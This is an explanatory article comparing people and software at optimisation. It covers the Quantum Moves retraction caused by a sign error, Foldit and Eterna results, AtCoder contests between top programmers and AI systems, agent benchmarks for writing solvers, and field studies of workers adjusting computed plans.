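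### A minus sign

It remained unclear why KASS did so badly when another version of the same algorithm worked well. Grønlund asked for the code and received it almost half a year later. *Explaining the poor performance of the KASS algorithm implementation* (Grønlund, 2020) traced the failure to one wrong sign.

At every step, the program calculated whether a stronger beam would raise or lower the fidelity. This calculation depends on how the tweezer's effect at a point x changes with its strength A. With the tweezer at position p, the effect is A × exp(−32(x − p)²), so its rate of change with A is exp(−32(x − p)²). The code wrongly had a minus sign in front of this expression, though the corresponding formula for position was correct. KASS therefore improved the tweezer's movements while gradually switching the beam off. At long durations it needed so few changes that it could finish before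 this did much harm, which is why it got as far as 0.29.

Grønlund corrected the sign, changed nothing else and ran the program from 50 of the original starting paths. The corrected program beat every player by a wide margin.

The runs that started from players' paths avoided the problem. Grønlund found that the group had used a different version of KASS for them, which barely changed the tweezer beam's strength from what the player had set. Players had turned the beam up, whereas the random paths began with a weaker beam that the program then weakened further. The paper had credited human insight with a difference that came largely from keeping the beam strong.

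The claim about two strategies failed too. When Grønlund plotted the players' original paths, almost all of them stopped short of the atom. The shovelling paths appeared only after the program had processed the originals. The program could not strengthen a weak beam, so it changed the tweezer's movements to compensate.

A plot of the beam's strength would have exposed the mistake before publication. In *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper*, ScienceAtHome regretted not running small tests like this and not being more open to the possibility of an error when others got different results. Mølmer and Sherson withdrew their reply in December 2019, and Nature retracted the paper on 22 July 2020 at the authors' request.

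ScienceAtHome describes the corrected program as roughly on par with the human-computer results, whereas Grønlund says it beats all the players. Both can be true, because ScienceAtHome compares the program with players' paths after a computer had improved them, and Grønlund compares it with the paths as the players drew them.

### Player paths as starting points

The group tested player-drawn starting points again with new code and a new game, Quantum Moves 2. *Crowdsourcing human common sense for quantum control* (Jensen, Gajdacz and colleagues, 2020) used three tasks from the game. One was a version of BringHomeWater. In the other two, players controlled a cloud of ultra-cold atoms, which they had to split in half in one task and shake into a particular higher-energy state in the other.

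| Task | Players | Gradient ascent from players' paths | Gradient ascent from random paths | Step-by-step method from random paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring Home Water | 536 | finds the best strategy | finds only a slower strategy | finds the best strategy most efficiently |
| Splitting | 193 | finds the best strategy | finds the best strategy | works only with extra time |
| Shake Up | 266 | best at some durations | best at other durations | fails |

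Gradient ascent from players' paths was the only method that did about as well as any other on all three tasks, which somewhat supports the reply that Mølmer and Sherson had withdrawn. But the advantage in Bring Home Water may have come partly from the smoothness of players' paths, since a person moving a cursor cannot jump from place to place. The best strategy in that game begins with the tweezer behind the atom, on the side away from the target. A random path takes a new position at every step, so to stay behind the atom long enough, it would have to land on that side about 29 times in a row, with a one in four chance each time. The probability of this is below one in 10^17.

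Jensen and colleagues tested this explanation with random paths made of a few long, flat segments. With four segments or fewer, about 1% to 3.5% of runs found the best strategy, compared with 13% of runs from players' paths. Players therefore contributed more than long, steady movements. But the researchers expected random paths made of a few sloping lines to do much better than the flat ones. They presented the experiment as a comparison with methods that use no knowledge of the problem, and warned that it did not show that players' paths were better than starting paths chosen by an expert.

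Player paths were most useful when the researchers allowed only a few computer runs. In Shake Up, 30 runs starting from the most promising player paths gave a usable estimate of the minimum duration 95% of the time, compared with 7% for 30 runs starting from random paths. Random paths needed about 260 runs to match the player paths. These run counts don't include the human work. Players drew, and sometimes improved, nearly 10,000 paths, and the researchers chose the most promising ones. Selecting random paths in the same way helped less, so selection alone does not explain the result.

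In the new game, players could also start and stop gradient ascent on their own devices. Their best estimates of the minimum duration needed to reach a fidelity of 0.99 were within 1% of the best result in Bring Home Water and within 2% in Splitting. In Shake Up they were about 7% worse because many players stopped the program too early.

### Ten proteins of unknown shape

The problem in Foldit, which the University of Washington released in 2008, has no such simple solution. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, usually the one with the lowest energy. Even a small protein has around 1,000 independent ways to bend and turn. Many shapes have low energy, and moving from one to another often means passing through ones with much higher energy. Players reshape a protein on the screen, and their score is the negative of its energy, as calculated by the research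 program Rosetta.

In 2010 the game's developers published a comparison of players and a standard Rosetta procedure on ten proteins whose shapes were not yet public. Both started from the same models. The table shows the typical distance between corresponding points in the best-scoring model and the shape later measured in a laboratory, in ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre).

| Amino acids in the protein | Players' error (Å) | Rosetta's error (Å) |
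|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 102 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 136 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 116 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 158 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 81 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 135 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 105 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 36 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| 118 | 10.6 | 5.7 |

Of the ten proteins, the developers counted five wins for the players and three draws. Rosetta came closer on the other two, but its models were still basically wrong. Only two of the players' wins were large. The average error over all ten was almost the same, at 4.4 Å for players and 4.5 Å for Rosetta, because the players did so badly on one protein. Players had particular trouble when they had to start from a fully stretched chain.

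On the first protein, players fixed an error that Rosetta could not. Two neighbouring strands in the starting model were in each other's places. To swap them, a player had to pull much of the protein apart, which made the score far worse before it got better. The top player persisted for about two hours, and only 8% of players managed the swap. Rosetta also generated some partly swapped shapes, but it discarded them because their energy was too high. On the second protein, players could choose from ten starting models and picked the one closest to the real shape.

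### Rosetta with people at the controls

Foldit players could use much of Rosetta. One button rearranged the side branches of the chain, another made small adjustments to lower the energy, and a third rebuilt a section from known fragments. Players could also attach virtual rubber bands to pull parts together, or freeze parts that they wanted to keep. The developers had replaced Rosetta's random choices with human ones and left the rest of the search largely to the same algorithms. The comparison therefore tested how well people directed a program, and is little evidence of how they would do without one.

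Players also shared partial solutions within teams and wrote small programs, called recipes, that others could run. Foldit had 50,000 players, according to HHMI, the American medical research institute that employed one of the game's creators. The published results used the best-scoring model from these players, so they do not show how well a typical player did.

*Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* (2019) describes four proteins that players fitted to blurred microscope images in less than 48 hours. The winning players generally folded the chain by hand first and ran recipes, which are automatic tools, towards the end. The chip-making game also produced its best results when engineers worked first and algorithms finished.

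Foldit players have also competed with professionals. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* (2016) set 469 of them against two trained crystallographers, 61 students and two automatic programs. The task was to build a model of a yeast protein from X-ray measurements. A team of Foldit players produced the most accurate model, once the organisers had excluded parts of the protein with no fixed shape. The comparison covered only one protein and two professionals, but all the competitors had to fit the same experimental data.

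Popular accounts made stronger claims. Pavlus wrote in *Human Number Crunchers* (2010) that players predicted correct structures much more quickly than any algorithm could, and noted that searching every possibility would take millions of years. That estimate does not apply to Rosetta, which, like a route-planning program, does not search every possibility.

### Designing proteins that fold

Predicting a protein's shape means finding one that already exists, whereas designing a protein means choosing both a new shape and a sequence of amino acids that will fold into it. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 has 20^100, or about 10^130, possible sequences (*Protein engineering*, 2026).

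In *De novo protein design by citizen scientists* (2019), Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues gave Foldit players seven days to turn a stretched chain of 60 to 100 identical amino acids into a new protein. At first the top-scoring designs were long, open spirals with no core. They had very low energy, but real chains like these do not settle into one stable shape. A good design needs low energy in the intended shape and higher energy in every other shape, and the score measured only the energy of the intended shape. The developers added rules that required a core and penalised some other shortcuts.

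Players then produced compact bundles of spirals, called helices, and avoided flat sheets because sheets scored worse. When the developers limited the share of helices, players designed mixed proteins that looked convincing to experts but mostly failed in the laboratory. They failed because Rosetta underestimated the energy of strained bends in the chain. Scientists had not noticed this flaw because they usually built designs from fragments of natural proteins, where such bends are rare. The developers corrected the formula and gave players better tools for avoiding strain.

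| Designs | Tested in the laboratory | Folded and stable |
|---|---|---|
| Helices only | 12 | 6 (50%) |
| Helices and sheets, before the correction | 37 | 4 (11%) |
| Helices and sheets, after the correction | 97 | 46 (47%) |

Fifty-six of the 146 designs folded as stable single molecules. They came from 36 players and had 20 different overall shapes, one of them unknown in nature. Koepnick and colleagues measured four of the structures in detail, and all were within 1.7 Å of the players' models. According to *Recent advances in de novo protein design* (2021), players had made more than ten million models, so the 146 that reached the laboratory were a tiny selection.

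Koepnick's team did not run a direct contest between players and a program. They report a higher success rate for mixed proteins than in earlier published work, but that work used different tools. They found a clear difference in how players and Rosetta searched. The five players who cooperated on one successful design branched off in several directions at 17 points, whereas a typical automatic procedure does so at two. Players also accepted large increases in energy on the way to a better design, as they had in the strand-swapping puzzle.

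### Rules for designing RNA

Eterna poses a related problem for RNA, a chain of four kinds of base. Some bases pair up and fold the chain into loops and stems. The player gets a target pattern of pairs and must find a sequence that folds into it. A chain of 80 bases has 4^80, or about 10^48, possible sequences. The pattern can be drawn in two dimensions, so the problem is easier to show on a screen than protein folding.

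In 2014 Jeehyung Lee and colleagues described results from a community of 37,000 players. A laboratory made selected designs and measured how they folded, and players used the results in the next round. Over dozens of rounds, the players worked out rules for successful designs, including several things to avoid that specialists had not recognised. The researchers used machine learning to combine the best rules into a program, EteRNABot. In a dozen new design tests, both the players and EteRNABot did significantly better than earlier programs. The players had an advantage over those programs because they received laboratory feedback.

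A later test set, Eterna100, has 100 puzzles and uses a computer model of folding, with no laboratory work, to check solutions. Expert players had solved all of them, while the best of six programs tested in 2016 solved 54. By 2018 a program called NEMO, which combines random sampling with a few design rules, had solved 95 of the original puzzles, almost eliminating the experts' lead. Counts from different years are not always comparable, because some of the original puzzles appear to have no solution under a newer version of the folding model, and researchers have replaced them.

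### Why only one claim collapsed

For Quantum Moves, the evidence that numerical methods failed was a difference between two simulated durations, 0.29 for the program and 0.20 for searches that started from players' paths. A working program then also reached 0.20, which left no support for the claim. The players had looked better because the first program was flawed, and nothing in the game could reveal the flaw.

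In Foldit, laboratory tests revealed a flaw in the software that had made the players' designs worse. The 56 proteins fold whether or not another program could have designed them. Eterna's laboratory rounds provided the same kind of evidence. The 2010 comparison is easier to challenge, because a better program might have beaten the players on the same ten proteins. But Rosetta was among the leading programs of the time, many other groups had used and tested it, and the correct answers came from laboratory measurements.

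In 2020, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2, trained on known protein structures, predicted the shapes of most proteins in an international blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods can measure them. Other machine-learning programs now do the two jobs that Koepnick's players did, generating new protein shapes and choosing sequences to fit them. A scientist who wanted the shape of one of the ten proteins from 2010 would now start with a prediction from a program like AlphaFold 2. The players' wins over Rosetta therefore don't show how they would compare with current programs.

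Some of the remaining work for players is checking protein models and proposing new molecules. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (2025) reports that Foldit players improved protein models that scientists had built from X-ray data. In *Drugit* (2025), players suggested several thousand small molecules that might attach to a particular human protein. Experts and programs chose some of them for testing, and one attached in the way its designer had intended. Neither result shows that players beat a current program. To test that, researchers could give players and a learned design program the same targets and have a laboratory make an equal number of designs from each.

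## Who wins when people and AI systems both write the optimisation program?

AI systems have won the latest contests of this kind. An OpenAI model narrowly lost to a person in July 2025. That December, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI finished ahead of 804 people, and in July 2026 another OpenAI system finished far ahead of some of the world's best contestants. These contests lasted hours or days, and their problems were new to everyone. AI systems have a weaker record against specialised solvers that people have refined for years, such as those for the travelling salesman problem.

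### Writing a solver for unseen instances

Players of Foldit and Quantum Moves worked on one instance at a time, such as a particular protein. In the heuristic contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder, contestants write a program, and AtCoder scores it on many instances they have not seen. A computer does the searching for both people and AI systems, so the contest compares them as designers of algorithms.

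Solving a routing problem by hand and writing a program to solve it require different skills. Unaided people draw tours about 10% longer than the optimum, but people also wrote the travelling salesman solvers Concorde and LKH. A designer has to work out which changes to a tour are worth trying and how a program can test them quickly, which doesn't require keeping 50 cities in mind. A good idea then helps on every instance rather than a single map.

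According to *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), AtCoder holds 10 to 18 optimisation contests a year, each with one new problem and about 1,000 participants. Short contests last about four hours and long ones a week or two. Nobody knows the best possible score, often because the problem is NP-hard. In one contest, each contestant's program received a large set of delivery requests on a grid. It had two seconds to choose a fixed number of them and find a short route that made each pickup before the matching delivery.

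Contestants can generate practice instances, watch how their program behaves on them and submit improved versions. Each submission runs on 50 to 300 hidden instances. In long contests, a larger set of new instances decides the final ranking.

### Robots and walls, July 2025

About a dozen of the best contestants compete in Tokyo at the World Tour Finals. AtCoder (2025) invited the leaders of its 2024 ranking, and OpenAI entered a model as an exhibition. In the task, AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning*, robots stand on a grid with some walls, and each has its own destination. Before they move, the program may add walls and divide the robots into groups that it can move together. The aim is to use as few moves as possible.

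Suppose one robot has to move three squares right and another, in a different row, has to move five. Moving them separately takes eight commands. If the program puts them in one group and adds a wall just beyond the first robot's destination, five commands are enough, because the wall stops the first robot while the second keeps moving.

Contestants had ten hours and had to wait five minutes between submissions. GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions?* (2025) reports that Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho, won with 1,812,272,558,909 points against the model's 1,654,675,725,406. The 9.5% margin is in contest points, so it does not mean Dębiak's plans were 9.5% shorter.

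The model led for most of the contest. According to ITC.ua's *Humans are still better*, Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, said the model was faster at raw optimisation but less creative than humans.

### Machines that build machines, December 2025

Entrants in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 (AHC058) had four hours to write a program that planned 500 turns of a production game. Some machines in the game make apples, others make those machines, and so on, and the program had to decide which machines to upgrade and in what order. Sakana AI entered ALE-Agent, a system that uses language models to write many programs in parallel, tests them and uses what it learns to write the next batch.

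ALE-Agent's final program began with a greedy method that always chose the upgrade that looked best at the time. This can undervalue machines that are not running yet. Suppose that, in a simplified version of the game, a builder would produce one apple machine a turn for the last ten turns, but those machines make nothing until a separate upgrade switches them on. A program that counts only current output would assign the builder a value of zero and never buy it.

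ALE-Agent's "virtual power" rule values idle machines as if they were already working. If the rule credits each machine with one apple a turn, the first new machine has nine turns left to work, the second has eight, and so on, for a total of 45 apples. The builder now looks worth buying, and the program can buy the other upgrade later.

The program then improved the plan by simulated annealing, making small changes such as swapping two steps. In the standard method, the program accepts a change that lowers the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T, the temperature, falls during the run. A loss of 10 points has a 37% chance of acceptance when T is 10 but 0.7% when T is 2, so the search explores widely at first and becomes more selective later.

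Iwata identified the main decision in this game as which series of machines to invest in, and small changes don't work well for that decision. A program that moves its investment from one series to another a step at a time passes through plans that split the investment and do worse than investing in either series alone. If five changes in a row each lose 10 points, the chance of accepting all five is only 0.7%, even when T is 10.

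A large-neighbourhood move avoids this by replacing a big part of the plan at once. ALE-Agent's program had three kinds of these moves, which rebuilt the plan with greedy methods. Sakana AI found that they contributed significantly to the score. Foldit players got past a similar obstacle when they pulled a protein apart to swap two strands.

Sakana AI calls ALE-Agent's winning algorithm novel. It went beyond what Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected, but the human runner-up, yosupo, also used large-neighbourhood moves. Nochide had thought the problem would be hard for language models because a good greedy method requires insight gained from experiments. Nochide found no sign of that insight in ALE-Agent's logs and judged that people still did the greedy part better. Nochide attributed the win to an unexpected annealing method and an overwhelming number of trials.

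ALE-Agent made its first submission after two hours and immediately took first place. It made 4,773 calls to two language models during the contest, or about 20 a minute, at a total cost of about $1,300. Its lead over yosupo was only 0.08%, according to the scores in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), although the difference in apples depends on the scoring formula. ALE-Agent's rating over all its contests was 2592, equivalent to 66th place among active contestants.

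### Two days in July 2026

For the next World Tour Finals, the organisers chose a problem designed to suit people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), contestants had two days to work on one problem. They had to wait five minutes between submissions and could not submit from 22:00 to 08:00. The final ranking used new instances and counted only each contestant's last valid submission. Any person who came first and beat the AI would have received an extra 600,000 yen.

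No human competitor matched OpenAI's score. Dębiak wrote that OpenAI had "completely demolished human competitors" and guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match it, but stressed that this was hard to predict. The human field was strong, with one finalist, montplusa, rated 3134 (AtCoder, 2026), far above ALE-Agent's 2592.

| Contest | Time | Human field | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
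| World Tour Finals, July 2025 | 10 hours | about a dozen finalists | Dębiak first, OpenAI's model second |
| AHC058, December 2025 | 4 hours | 804 participants | ALE-Agent first |
| World Tour Finals, July 2026 | 2 days | about a dozen finalists | OpenAI's system first by a wide margin |

### Computation, preparation and sleep

heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reports that all contestants in 2025 used identical hardware supplied by AtCoder. That hardware almost certainly did not include the computers that ran OpenAI's model. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* notes that OpenAI did not say which model it used.

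Somewhat more is known about the 2026 system. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Borys Minaiev, who described a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with no internet access and a small surrounding program to scale up computation. He was speaking the next day, during a separate contest for exact algorithms. His description does not include how many attempts the system made in parallel or what they cost, so Sakana AI's figures for AHC058 are much more useful for judging what a win requires.

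Some of the work can also happen before the contest starts. *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい* (laiso, 2026) describes a contest to speed up a web service, which an agent won after working alone for eight hours. Its owner had spent over three months preparing the software that directed it. Human contestants also prepare for years, but a company can copy its preparation to as many machines as it can afford.

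Dębiak had hardly slept for three days by the end of the 2025 final. The overnight break in 2026 gave people time to rest, but it only stopped submissions. If OpenAI's system kept working while the finalists slept, it had up to ten more hours to work on the problem than they did.

OpenAI sponsored both finals, and Sakana AI developed a benchmark with AtCoder. Neither connection is a good reason to doubt the scores, which came from running the programs on hidden instances. But companies can choose which contests to enter and publicise, so their best-known results may not be typical. ALE-Agent's other results varied widely. In May 2025, for example, it came 21st among more than 1,000 people, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* (2025).

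### Forty past contests

Imajuku and colleagues tested language models on 40 past AtCoder problems and compared their scores with those of the original contestants. AtCoder turns each contestant's rank into a performance figure, usually between 0 and 3,500, which allows comparisons between contests. The table shows the averages, which for ALE-Agent cover only ten of the problems.

| Contestant | Short contests | Long contests | Overall position among people |
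|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 1252 | 1257 | – |
| o4-mini, improving its program for four hours | 1677 | 1307 | top 22% |
| ALE-Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2285 | 1474 | top 7% |

These models are now old, but the results show how a few good contests can make a system look better than it is. AtCoder designed its long-run rating to reward high scores without penalising low ones, so that people would take risks. o4-mini ranked in the top 12% by this rating. It reached a performance of 2400 about as often as people with similar ratings, but it reached 1600 on only 32.5% of problems, while those people reached it on 56.2%.

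ALE-Agent tried about 1,000 programs per problem, far more than a person could write. Imajuku and colleagues suggest that trying many programs matters more in short contests, while success in long ones depends on more sophisticated ideas. However, the AI systems had only four hours even on problems that had taken people one or two weeks, which may explain much of their weaker performance in long contests.

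These results date quickly. ALE-Agent's score on AHC039, one of the short contests, would have placed it fifth. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* reports that a later system, which kept training its model while it worked on the problem, slightly beat the best human score. *KAPSO* (2026) reports an agent that ranked in the top 6% on the same kind of test for $915, slightly better and cheaper than ALE-Agent.

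### Do people catch up in longer contests?

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more time and compared their progress with what they would gain by restarting repeatedly and keeping the best attempt. If one contestant makes n independent attempts and another makes m, the best of all n + m is equally likely to be any of them, so the first contestant wins with probability n/(n + m). A contestant with ten times as many attempts as its opponent wins 10 times out of 11, equivalent to a lead of 400 Elo points.

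An agent that learns from its work should gain more than 400 points from each tenfold increase in computation. Several agents exceeded this rate at first but later fell below it. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents commit early to one approach and then have difficulty switching to another.

In seven contests of 10 to 14 days, people gained more from each later doubling of time. On one of these problems, Liu and colleagues ran agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 for up to three days. The agents' progress soon levelled off, and the ten best people eventually overtook them.

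Part of this difference may come from selection. The human groups included only people who finished in the top 10 or top 50, so they were more likely to have had good ideas late in the contest. The agents' results included all their sessions.

An agent can also do better if its computation is divided differently. On a shape-packing problem, three parallel sessions beat a single session with the same total budget by 264 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of 82%. They beat ten shorter sessions by 355 points. OpenAI's system in the 2026 final may have used parallel attempts to avoid getting stuck. Dębiak guessed that people could match the system with a few more days. His guess is consistent with the human pattern, but nobody has tested it.

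### Thirty minutes or thirty years of human work

AI systems also do well when people have little time to write a program. In *CO-Bench*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025) acted as the human experts and spent up to 30 minutes on each of 36 problems, with search engines and AI tools allowed. An agent using the model o3-mini did better on 25 of them. The human programs were slightly more reliable, producing valid solutions for every test instance on 22 problems, compared with 20 for the agent.

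Specialised solvers, which can contain decades of human work, are much harder to beat. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared them with 16 learned methods on eight kinds of problem, allowing an hour per instance. Three language-model agents that wrote their own solvers had average gaps of 7% to 10% on the easier instances and 19% to 31% on the harder ones. An invalid or missing solution counted as a gap of 100%, so these averages reflect failures as well as poor solutions.

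One agent beat the specialised solver on the easier instances of a graph problem, and another did so on large delivery-routing problems. But the agents did badly on the travelling salesman problem, which is also about routing. Their programs mostly combined known methods, especially simulated annealing and large-neighbourhood search.

Neural networks that produce solutions directly had particular trouble with unfamiliar instances. One of them, LEHD, had a gap of only 0.72% on a standard set of travelling salesman problems, but 10% on the easier FrontierCO instances and 77% on the harder ones. The largest instance had 10 million cities, and LEHD could not finish a tour of it within the hour allowed.

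Newer agents can start from a specialised solver and try to improve it. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a leading travelling salesman program that keeps a population of tours and combines them to make better ones. The agents developed their versions on maps of 5,087 to 19,402 cities. Lv and colleagues then tested those versions on unseen maps of 21,215 to 47,608 cities, with an hour per run.

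| Program | Average gap on development maps | Average gap on unseen maps |
|---|---|---|
| Original, population of 300 tours | 0.371% | 2.241% |
| Original, population of 100 tours | 0.022% | 0.014% |
| Improved by Kimi K3 | 0.006% | 0.014% |
| Improved by DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.005% | 0.020% |
| Improved by GLM-5.3 | 0.008% | 0.051% |
| Improved by GPT-6 Astra | 0.003% | 0.073% |

Every agent greatly improved on the original settings, but changing only the population size worked at least as well on the unseen maps. GPT-6 Astra's version was the best on the development maps but the worst of the four on the larger ones, mainly because it did poorly on the two largest.

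The agents made more lasting improvements in flow-shop scheduling, where every job passes through the same machines in the same order. On larger unseen instances, they cut the average gap of the program they were given from 2.05% to between 0.45% and 1.08%. When agents wrote a flow-shop solver from scratch, they also beat the human-written programs in this comparison. They remained far behind expert solvers on the travelling salesman problem, glass cutting and truck loading.

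With a larger budget, an agent-written program can outperform specialised solvers. *Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver* (Healey, 2026) describes one for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. It solved more levels in two standard collections than any published solver, including 24 that no program had solved before. On the smaller collection, which has 3,272 levels, it solved 10 more than the previous best program at a limit of ten minutes per level.

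The project took 14 days and used about 430 subagents and 15,000 hours of processor time. The models would have cost about $3,500 at standard prices. Healey wrote none of the code but directed the work throughout, often by dictating instructions into a phone, so the solver is a joint product of a person and AI.

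## Do people improve the plans that software computes?

In AtCoder's contests, the organisers set the scoring rule, so the program with the best score wins by definition. In a workplace, the score comes from a model that may leave out things the staff know about, so the plan that scores best may not work best in practice. People who change computed plans sometimes improve them and sometimes make them worse. They seem to help most where the model lacks information.

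### A school with no parking before 8:30

A van leaves its depot at 8:00 with deliveries for several houses and a school. The software compares two routes by driving time. Visiting the school first takes 40 minutes and visiting it last takes 43, so the software chooses the school-first route. But nobody may park outside the school before 8:30. A driver who arrives earlier has to park around the corner and walk, which adds 6 minutes. The school-first route therefore takes 46 minutes, 3 minutes longer than the school-last route.

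A driver who leaves the school until last has an optimality gap of 3/40, or 7.5%, by the software's score, but in practice finishes 3 minutes sooner than one who follows the software's route. The solver found the best answer to the problem it was given. If someone adds 6 minutes to any arrival at the school before 8:30, it will return the school-last route too.

*Human-guided search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2009) describes how people often know more about a problem than they can specify in advance, and how some of what they know can't be expressed in a form the software accepts. People may also have to justify a plan to colleagues or repair it when a truck breaks down, and the objective function usually doesn't measure how easy a plan is to justify or repair.

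### What Amazon's drivers did differently

In 2021 Amazon ran a public contest based on the idea that experienced drivers know things that are not built into its software. The aim was to match good drivers rather than to find the shortest tour. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data. Contestants received 6,112 routes that drivers had followed in five American metropolitan areas, with an average of 148 stops each. Their programs had to predict the order in which drivers had visited the stops on 3,072 other routes.

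The winning team, Just Passing Through, which included William Cook, compared drivers' routes with optimal ones. The team's *JPT Optimization* gives averages for 1,107 routes that Amazon had rated as high quality and on which every package was delivered. A score of 0 means a perfect match with the driver's order.

| Tour | Driving time in the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 10,853 s | 0.0703 |
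| Shortest that finishes each zone before starting another | 11,235 s | 0.0487 |
| The same, with the zones in the driver's order | 11,725 s | 0.0051 |
| Driver's own | 12,250 s | 0 |

The drivers' tours were 13% longer than the shortest possible, a gap similar to the one found when people draw tours on a screen. But the drivers had a reason to accept some of the extra distance. Amazon assigns every stop to a zone, and packages for the same zone apparently travel in the same bag. A driver who finishes one zone before starting the next can empty a bag and fold it up.

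Keeping zones together adds 382 seconds to the shortest tour. With about 20 zones of 7 stops, that is less than 3 seconds per stop, which a driver could easily recover by finding packages faster. The full difference of 1,397 seconds is about 10 seconds per stop, and convenience less clearly makes up for all of that. Some of it may come from poor routing, and some from delivery time windows, which the shortest tour ignores. These windows applied to about 19 of the 239 packages on an average training route.

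The pattern also may not come entirely from the drivers' own knowledge. Amazon gives them a sheet that lists their bags by zone, so they may partly be following the order the warehouse used to sort and load the packages.

Just Passing Through built these habits into a local-search program. For each new route, the program searched for an old route through many of the same zones, derived rules such as "visit zone X before zone Y", and penalised tours that broke them. Together with patterns in the zone labels, this lowered the score on the 1,107 routes to 0.0199.

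A solver can therefore learn much of what drivers do, but the contest score does not measure whether the drivers' choices are good, because a program that copied a bad habit would score better than one that corrected it. Amazon reduced this risk by testing only on routes it had rated highly, but it did not have drivers try alternative routes.

### Packers who switch to a bigger box

A field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba tested a change to the plans its software computes for warehouse workers. The software chooses a box for each order and an arrangement of the items, with the aim of wasting as little space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which made packing slower.

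They distinguish two causes. In an "information deviation", the worker has information that the software lacks and has a better solution. For example, the worker might see that an item is too fragile to go under another. In a "complexity deviation", the worker cannot or does not want to carry out the instructions exactly. According to Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, this can happen when an order has many items or oddly shaped ones. The worker may try several times to pack an arrangement that just fits in theory, then give up and fetch a larger box.

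Sun and colleagues trained a program to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and had the software prescribe a larger box for those packages from the start. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new instructions. The two-week experiment in 2018 covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to co-author Van Mieghem's summary of the paper. Among the packages the program had picked out, the share that workers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and the average packing time fell by 4.5%.

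Larger boxes cost more, but Miller reports that the time saved was worth more than the extra cardboard and that the method could save Alibaba over $2.6 million a year. The new plan looks worse in the original model, which assumed that packers would follow every instruction perfectly. If workers were going to switch to a larger box anyway, giving it to them at the start was quicker, even when they were wrong about needing it.

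### Merchants who keep slow-selling products

At an American-style chain of car-parts shops, merchants' overrides of the software's decisions did more harm than good on average. The software flagged poorly selling products for removal from particular shops, and the merchants could keep them. They overrode about half of its decisions (Vorotyntseva and Honhon, 2026, *A Behavioral Study of Assortment Planning*).

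Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, measured the effect of merchants overriding the software by randomising shops separately for each of 4,397 products. The company followed the software in about 15% of the shops where a product was flagged and let the merchants' decision stand in the rest. Comparing the same product in both groups of shops separates the effect of the override from any differences between the kinds of product merchants preferred to keep and those they didn't.

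The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining ones, probably because past sales are a poor guide to a growing product's future. A part for a recent car model may sell slowly now and much better once those cars are old enough to need repairs. A merchant can foresee this, but software that removes products with weak sales would drop the part. For a product that has sold for years, the sales record already contains most of what the merchant knows.

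Results from other companies fit this explanation. In a field experiment on prices charged to business customers, *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* found that a model of a salesperson's decisions earned more in most cases, but human judgement was better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer improved forecasts when there was little past data or conditions were uncertain. They made forecasts worse when others pressured them or their incentives conflicted with the company's.

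People may also improve a plan only because the software was weak. Columbia Business School describes a company that let local staff adjust its central prices. The staff were making up for information that the company had but didn't use. A later analysis estimated that using it to tailor central prices to each market could have raised profits by up to 27% more.

### Freezing part of a solution

People can also intervene while the software is still searching. In Klau and colleagues' system, a user looks at the current solution on a screen and marks each part as one the solver can move freely, can shift only to make room, or must leave in place.

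Suppose a route visits seven customers, which can be put in 5,040 orders. If the user freezes the third customer, the solver can only swap the first two with each other and rearrange the last four among themselves, which leaves 2 × 24 = 48 orders. This greatly reduces the solver's work, but it excludes the best route if the user has frozen the wrong customer.

Four students, each with two to four hours of training, guided a solver for ten minutes at a time. In Delivery, they tried to deliver as many packages as possible within a limited driving distance. In Crossing, they rearranged the points of a network to reduce the number of crossing lines. The solver used tabu search, a local search that can accept a change that makes the solution worse and temporarily forbids undoing recent changes. The table compares 20 guided solutions per problem with those the same solver found alone.

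| Time for the solver alone | Delivery: guided solution better / worse | Crossing: better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16 / 4 | 14 / 3 / 3 |
| 60 minutes | 8 / 12 | 10 / 8 / 2 |
| 150 minutes | 4 / 16 | 9 / 9 / 2 |

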